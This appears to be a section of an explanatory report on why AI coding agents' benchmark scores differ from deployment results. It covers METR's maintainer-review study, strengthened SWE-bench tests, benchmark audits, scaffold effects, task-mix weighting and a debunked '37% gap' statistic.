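Even a customer who gets exactly the system the developer tested may judge its work by a different standard. On SWE-bench, a patch counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. In practice, a maintainer also reads the patch before merging it and may reject it because it is hard to follow, ignores the project's conventions or breaks something the tests don't cover. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how often the two results differ.

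### Four maintainers and 296 patches

For the study, which METR published in March 2026, Parker Whitfill and colleagues recruited four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

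The researchers uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers decided whether to accept the patch or request changes, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to something they could merge. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers. They were not told who had written each patch, although they may have recognised some of the human ones.

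METR compared the maintainers' verdicts with the automatic grader's on the same patches. It assumed the maintainers would reject every patch that had failed the tests, so the main comparison depends on the 265 AI patches that had passed. To check this assumption, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue.

### The correction for strict reviewers

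The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them at the time. Some of the AI patches they refused might therefore also have got through on another day or with another reviewer. METR corrects for this by dividing by the human figure:

$$\text{corrected acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{raw acceptance rate}}{0.68}.$$

A model with a raw rate of 34% gets a corrected rate of 50%. This correction is valid if reviewers accept 68% of the patches that deserve merging and none of the others. If they also accept some bad patches, the corrected rate is too high.

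On average, the acceptance rate was 34.9 points below the automatic score before the correction and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These two gaps also determine the average rates:

| Standard | Average over the five models |
|---|---|
| Passes the tests | about 58% |
| Accepted by a maintainer, corrected | about 33% |
| Accepted by a maintainer, raw | about 23% |

After the correction, maintainers would refuse about 42% of the patches that pass the tests, which METR describes as roughly half.

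METR gives the corrected gap a standard error of 2.7 points, but this leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 human patches, the true figure could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it isn't clear whether pytest has higher standards or just had a stricter reviewer.

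The gap remains large even when small flaws are forgiven. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, including many they had refused. When METR counted every AI patch that met that standard as a success, the models' scores were still only about half as high as under the automatic grader.

### Reasons for rejection and the trend

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for example too long or not up to the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due only to code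 quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models.

Acceptance also seemed to improve more slowly than the automatic scores, by 9.6 points a year. The evidence for this is weak, because the standard error is 5.5 points and the trend is based on only five models. Among models that led the field when they were released, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend went the other way.

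METR also expressed the results as a time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by the maintainers. These figures are rough because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow range of lengths.

### One attempt without feedback

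The corrected 33% is an estimate of how many patches would be acceptable when first submitted. Human developers usually get comments and revise their work, but the agents had one attempt and no feedback. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems with quality and project standards. A programmer who sends a patch back with a comment may well get a mergeable one in return, but has to spend time reading the first version.

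Some of METR's choices favoured the agents. The researchers removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook the absence of tests, which real projects often require. But the maintainers couldn't use the automated checks that normally run on a new patch. They knew the patches had passed a set of tests, but had to look for other faults themselves. They may therefore have missed some errors or been more cautious about the code.

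The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. The gap may differ for current models, particularly if developers have since trained them to follow a project's conventions.

### Tests that miss wrong code

Some of the patches the maintainers rejected didn't work, and better tests could have caught them. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) measured how much weak tests inflate scores on SWE-bench Verified.

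One benchmark task is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The new method uses an environment variable, which can hold only text, so the human developers' patch converts the password to text first. The test uses the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 AI-written patches passed without the conversion. Those patches would fail for anyone who had entered a password such as 12345 as a number.

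Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to find such weaknesses and write additional tests. The model first wrote tests for the code affected by the human developers' patch, including lines that no test had run. Running a line doesn't prove that it works, as the password example shows, so GPT-5 then wrote deliberately faulty patches. If a faulty patch passed all the tests so far, GPT-5 wrote another test to catch it.

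The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. Of these, 2,184 (19.8%) failed, which lowered the agents' scores by an average of 14.6 points. The top agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place, while the second-place agent fell from 77.4% to 65.4% and moved into first. On 150 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, so a difficult benchmark can have weak tests too.

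The new tests can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 in which a new test required some detail of the human developers' patch that other correct solutions might lack. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the average drop to 11.2 points. Yu and colleagues describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that this is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

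A closer look at 100 rejected patches suggests that most of the errors were real. The logic was wrong in 47, and another 35 solved the main problem but missed special cases.

If the new tests had also rejected a fifth of the passing patches in METR's study, the average automatic score would have fallen by about 11 points, a little under half of the 24-point gap. This is only a rough guide to how much weak tests contributed, because the agents and tasks were different and a maintainer who reads a patch may miss an error that a test would catch.

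### Requirements that no test covers

Some defects don't affect what a program does today, so no test of its behaviour can reveal them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C++ project. The task was to create a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning the program prints. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for only the first line and sent the rest straight to the same output.

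The user sees the same text either way. But if the maintainers later change LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the first line of each such warning will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. The benchmark counts this as a reason to reject the patch.

Lu and colleagues at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode in response to findings like METR's. The maintainers of 36 projects supplied the tasks and marking criteria. A patch scores zero if it fails any requirement that a maintainer would insist on before merging it. Otherwise it earns points for meeting the remaining criteria. The grader combines tests, limits on which files may change, and a language model that judges quality.

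In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version from October, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. These scores don't separate wrong code from poor code, so they don't show how many points models lost on the untested requirements. They suggest that newer models still have trouble meeting maintainers' standards on difficult tasks.

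Benchmark builders can turn some unwritten rules into tests. Each task in *SWE-Gate* (2026) states an engineering requirement alongside the problem and has a separate test for that requirement. It also includes an example patch that fixes the problem but violates the requirement. This approach works when someone can state the rule in advance and check it by running the code, which is harder to do for readability or good design.

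Current models also fall short of human standards in work beyond open-source patches. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### Merge rates in working projects

METR's maintainers made hypothetical decisions about old issues. To study real decisions, researchers have mostly used AIDev, a large collection of pull requests that coding agents submitted on GitHub in 2025. *Will It Survive?* (2026) gives counts for 256 projects that received pull requests from both agents and people. These projects merged 2,302 of the 4,563 pull requests from agents (50%) and 2,386 of the 3,132 from people (76%).

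The 26-point difference is between agents and people, who may have worked on different problems. METR's similar-looking result came from grading the same patches in two ways. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a more closely matched comparison by Watanabe and colleagues, in which pull requests made with Claude Code were merged less often than those the same developers had written themselves for the same projects.

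An agent's acceptance rate depends heavily on which pull requests are counted. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reported rates of 45% for GitHub Copilot, the lowest of five agents, and 83% for OpenAI's Codex, the highest. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reported 68% for Copilot, but included only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on.

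Whether maintainers accept an agent's code also depends on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 941 attempts by agents to make software run faster. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier pull requests from agents accepted 33% of these attempts, while projects that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. Some of this difference may reflect the quality of the agents' work in each project, but some projects don't accept agents' pull requests at all.

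Projects reject some pull requests for reasons other than quality, such as when a pull request duplicates existing work or its reviewers never return to it. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects rejected 1,497 of 3,225 fixes from four agents, or 46%. But *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which only 35.7% of rejected pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent. If the same share held for the 1,497 rejected fixes, about 17% of all 3,225 fixes would have been rejected and shown a clear agent failure.

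Merge rates can also make agents look better than they are, because people may have spent a good deal of time on an agent's work before it was merged. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports on 717 pull requests that its researchers inspected by hand. Some of the merged ones had needed several rounds of feedback or included reviewers' own changes.

### Developers' time with and without AI

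METR measured that time in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them faster, and overestimated its effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

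The best models of the time solved 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so a slowdown was surprising. METR thinks its later study of maintainers makes the result slightly less surprising. If a patch passes the tests but isn't ready to merge, someone still has to find and fix its faults. The trial can't confirm this explanation, however, because the developers' tasks and ways of working also differed from the benchmark's.

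The 19% figure was measured with tools from early 2025 and probably no longer holds. METR (2026) ran a second trial starting in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time (between 38% less and 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (between 15% less and 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

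METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time, so the true speed-up was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more people from taking part.

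Asking developers directly avoids that problem but brings back the one from the first trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR asked the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, gave the lowest figures of any group. METR also looked at seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more. Two of them had public results that METR could see, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain.

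METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. Participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. This is evidence that newer models help more, but it doesn't show how working with either model compares with working without AI. The pilot also measured success by the script's running time, which doesn't depend on whether a colleague would accept the code.

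In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare those that adopted AI tools at different times. The comparison assumes that the firms would otherwise have developed similarly. After adopting coding agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. The number of completed tasks did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the difference to code review, which took longer after firms adopted agents, with more comments and a larger share of changes sent back for revision.

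## When a published score is not an upper bound

Customers can get better results than a published score suggests. Some benchmarks reject correct answers, testers don't always find the best way to run a model, and a company may mostly need work that the model does well.

### Correct work that fails the test

Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, automated review and attempts to cheat its tests before release, but within months its public trackers held more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit that followed. AI agents collected the reports and the logs of earlier runs, looked for faults and proposed repairs. Each task's reference solution was also run again to see if it still passed, and the maintainers decided which repairs to accept. They changed 28 of the 89 tasks and released the result as Terminal-Bench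 2.1 in May 2026.

In 16 of the 28 tasks, the tests did not match the instructions. For example, the instructions for query-optimize specified a database query in PostgreSQL, but according to Terminal-Bench the tests required the dialect of another system, Spark. Twelve tasks depended on software packages, websites or other outside resources that had changed since the release, and eight had problems with the machine, such as too little memory. Some tasks had more than one fault.

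| Task | Success rate before repair | Success rate after repair |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5% | 80% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5% | 69% |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5% | 67% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15% | 67% |
| sam-cell-seg | 0% | 53% |
| query-optimize | 50% | 43% |
| overfull-hbox | 53% | 37% |

The five tasks with the largest gains account for about 63% of the total change. On these tasks, the original tests had often rejected correct solutions. Success rates fell on ten of the 28 tasks after the repair. Some of these drops may be chance, but others came from stricter tests. In overfull-hbox, a broken setup had left the test with no correct answer to compare against, so it passed work that the repaired test rejects.

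Across all agents, the average success rate on the 28 repaired tasks rose from about 35% to 48%, which adds about 4 points to the average score on the whole benchmark. The effect varied by agent. Terminal-Bench lists a rise from 58.0% to 70.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, and a drop from 37.8% to 36.9% for GPT-5.4 mini in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own scaffold. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs did little to raise the scores of agents that rarely solve hard tasks.

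The ranking of the 19 agents hardly changed. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places. People who used version 2.0 to choose between models would usually have made the same choice with version 2.1, but their estimates of how much work an agent could do might have been wrong by 12 points.

The choice of repair also affects the score. In its own earlier corrected version of the benchmark, Z AI resolved mismatches between the instructions and the test by adding the test's requirements to the instructions. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, because telling the agent what the test requires can give away part of the answer.

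A similar audit of SWE-bench Pro found faults that could raise or lower scores. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI investigators, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while a panel of software engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249. Some tests fail correct work because they require details that the instructions never mention, and others pass incomplete work because they check too little. The engineers considered checking too little the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

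The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If nobody could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%, so at least 10 of those 80 points must have come from broken tasks. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered scores on a sample of SWE-bench Pro by 16.5 points, which also suggests that the benchmark's own tests often let wrong code through. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

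### Ability and ordinary service

Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into prompts, tools and settings to get a model's best performance. With poor elicitation, a model can fail tasks that it would solve in better conditions. The same models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 show how much the scaffold alone can matter:

| Model | Terminus 2 | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 54.8% | 77.3% |
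| GPT-5.4 mini | 36.9% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 68.5% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.8% | 70.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.5% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.2% | 56.9% |

A standard scaffold is a reasonable choice for comparing models, but 54.8% is not an upper bound for a programmer who uses GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex. That programmer could expect about 77% on the same tasks with the same time limits. Users may also find better methods after a benchmark result comes out. For example, GPT-6 Astra did much better at fast games once it could write code.

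Much of the difference between the scaffolds came from the time limit. More than half of all failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap of about 20 points between Codex and Terminus 2 disappeared for GPT-5.4, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. GPT-5.4 could do most of these tasks in either scaffold, but it worked more slowly in Terminus 2.

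For this reason, people who test models for dangerous abilities usually treat a score as a lower bound. A model that breaks into a test computer has the ability to do so, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better scaffold or more time. METR gave a similar caveat about its study of maintainers, in which the agents had one attempt and no feedback. OpenAI uses evaluation results to decide whether a model is safe to release, and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for its safety. Here, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because the developer may release a model without safeguards it needs.

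A score can be a lower bound on ability and an upper bound on ordinary service at the same time:

$$S(M, C_{\text{deployment}}) \;\le\; S(M, C_{\text{test}}) \;\le\; \max_{C} S(M, C).$$

The right-hand side is the model's score under the best possible conditions. Except by chance, no test score can exceed it if the grader is sound and the model hasn't seen the answers. The left-hand inequality is only an expectation, and it fails when users have better conditions than the tester, as the Codex example shows.

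A single-attempt score understates what an attacker who can keep trying could get from a model, but overstates how reliably the model would serve customers who need every answer to be right.

### A different mix of tasks

Even under identical conditions, a company's results can differ from the published score because its work contains a different mix of tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of tasks of type A and 40% of tasks of type B:

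| Mix of tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Benchmark: 80% A, 20% B | 84% |
| First company: 20% A, 80% B | 51% |
| Second company: A only | 95% |

The published score of 84% is 33 points too high for the first company and 11 points too low for the second.

To get a general formula, let $\ell_i$ be the loss on benchmark task $i$, here the chance of failure. Let $r_i$ be the relative use of that kind of task, meaning its share of the company's work divided by its share of the benchmark. For the first company, $r$ is $20/80 = 0.25$ for type A and $80/20 = 4$ for type B. Averaged over the $N$ benchmark tasks, $r$ is always 1, so

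$$L_{\text{deployed}} - L_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i \ell_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i = \operatorname{Cov}(r, \ell).$$

The covariance is positive if the company's work contains more of the tasks that the model does badly, and negative if it contains more of those it does well. For the first company it is

$$0.8 \times 0.25 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 4 \times 0.60 - 0.16 = 0.33,$$

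which is the 33-point gap. For the second it is −0.11.

The formula assumes that the model does as well on each type of task in deployment as in the test. It also can't account for work that isn't in the benchmark, such as programming with a company's private libraries.

Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, builds an economic model around this effect. "Jagged" refers to AI systems' uneven performance across tasks, even tasks that look alike. Gans concludes that losses in deployment exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organisation uses the system most for the tasks it handles worst. This use has to be measured relative to the benchmark. A company whose tasks are 70% type A and 30% type B mostly uses the model for what it does best, but gets a success rate of 78.5%, below the published 84%.

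The mix of tasks also affects which improvements are worth making. If a developer raises success on type B tasks from 40% to 60%, the benchmark score rises by 4 points, but the first company's success rate rises by 16. A developer who looks only at the benchmark score would undervalue this work. Gans recommends that providers publish results for each category of task, so that customers can recalculate the average for their own work.

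A different mix of tasks can also change which model is best. Suppose a second model succeeds on 80% of each type. It would lose to the first model on the benchmark, 80% to 84%, but the first company would get 80% with it instead of 51%. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) likewise points out that a comparison between two models depends partly on how many easy and hard tasks the benchmark contains. Koyejo and co-authors (2026) note that a plain average also treats every test item as equally valuable, although one mistake in a contract may do more harm than fifty in internal emails.

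An earlier paper, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), gives a reason to expect users to do worse than an average suggests. It compares a model's knowledge to a bridge, where the pillars are points of knowledge and the spans between them are questions the model can only answer by guessing. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8$ metres. An evaluation that counts every span equally therefore understates the risk to the user. Doubling the number of pillars would halve both kinds of span, but the user would still spend 80% of the crossing on the longer ones.

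This argument is theoretical, without data from real workloads, and it doesn't apply to a benchmark that samples tasks in proportion to how often users bring them. It also assumes that users can't tell where the model is weak. In the same paper, Gans considers users who can tell and who use the model only where it is reliable. They can get good results from a model that would be too risky to use for everything. In the example above, a company with both kinds of work could give the model only type A and see a 95% success rate, which would not count the work its employees still had to do themselves.

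### The "37% gap"

Readers looking for a standard discount to apply to any benchmark score may come across a widely circulated figure of 37%. An article from the AI Accelerator Institute says research from late 2025 found a gap of that size between AI agents' benchmark scores and their performance in real deployments. Firstsource's *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test* repeats the figure and adds that the research drew on production data from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business.

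*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) tested six agents on 300 tasks of the kind found in large companies, such as customer support and data analysis, but did not compare the results with the agents' performance in deployment. The closest it came was to have 15 people who lead AI deployments rate how ready the agents were for use. The paper's summary describes its scoring method as a better predictor of "production success", but the study compared the method only with these ratings.

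Mehta takes the 37% from an AWS paper, *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024), which the reference list attributes to the wrong authors. The paper compared a team of AI agents with a single agent that had all the team's tools. Language models simulated the users and the tools, and another language model judged the results. On 30 software tasks, the team succeeded 90% of the time and the single agent 53%. This difference of 37 percentage points, or 11 tasks, is the only 37% in the paper. It is the benefit of using a team in a simulation, and the paper contains no measurements from production. On the travel and mortgage tasks, the differences were 30 and 10 points.

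Another figure changed meaning in the same way. The AI Accelerator Institute says that agents' consistency fell from 60% to 25% "under production load". Mehta's source for these numbers is τ-bench, which simulates the customers. The 60% is the success rate in a single attempt and the 25% is the rate of succeeding in all eight attempts, so the drop comes from a stricter measure, not load.

Even a properly measured average drop in scores would be a poor guide to any particular case. Storing a model's weights in 8 bits lowered scores by less than 1 point, while having members of the public answer with a medical chatbot's help, rather than testing the chatbot alone, lowered them by at least 60 points.

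### Gaps from separate studies

It is also tempting to build a discount for a particular use by combining several studies. For example, METR found that about 58% of AI-written patches passed the tests but only about 33% would be acceptable to maintainers. Kim and colleagues found that realistic requests lowered test scores by 6.4 points. Suppose the same drop applied to METR's agents, so that 51.6% of their patches passed. Multiplying would give an acceptance rate of

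$$33\% \times \frac{51.6}{58} \approx 29\%.$$

This assumes that maintainers would have accepted the lost patches at the same rate as the others. If they would have refused all the lost patches, the acceptance rate stays at 33%. If they would have accepted all of them, it falls to about 27%, and it could fall further if short requests also make the remaining patches worse. The two studies aren't enough to determine the actual rate, because neither changed both conditions at once and they used different models and tasks.

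The Terminal-Bench results show that two test conditions can interact strongly. Switching from Terminus 2 to Codex raised GPT-5.4 mini's score by about 30 points with the standard time limits but by only 5 with the longest ones. An estimate of the scaffold's effect made under one of these time limits would be off by about 25 points under the other.

Because of this interaction, there is also no single correct way to divide a gap among its causes. The scaffold appears to account for 30 points if a tester changes it before extending the time, but only 5 if the tester extends the time first. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) writes the gap between benchmark and deployment as a sum of such contributions, but treats this breakdown as an approximation because it depends on the order of the changes. The paper uses it only to decide which assumptions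 to test first, giving priority to those with a large effect in several orders. A company that needs only the total gap can run the model on a sample of its own tasks, under its own conditions.
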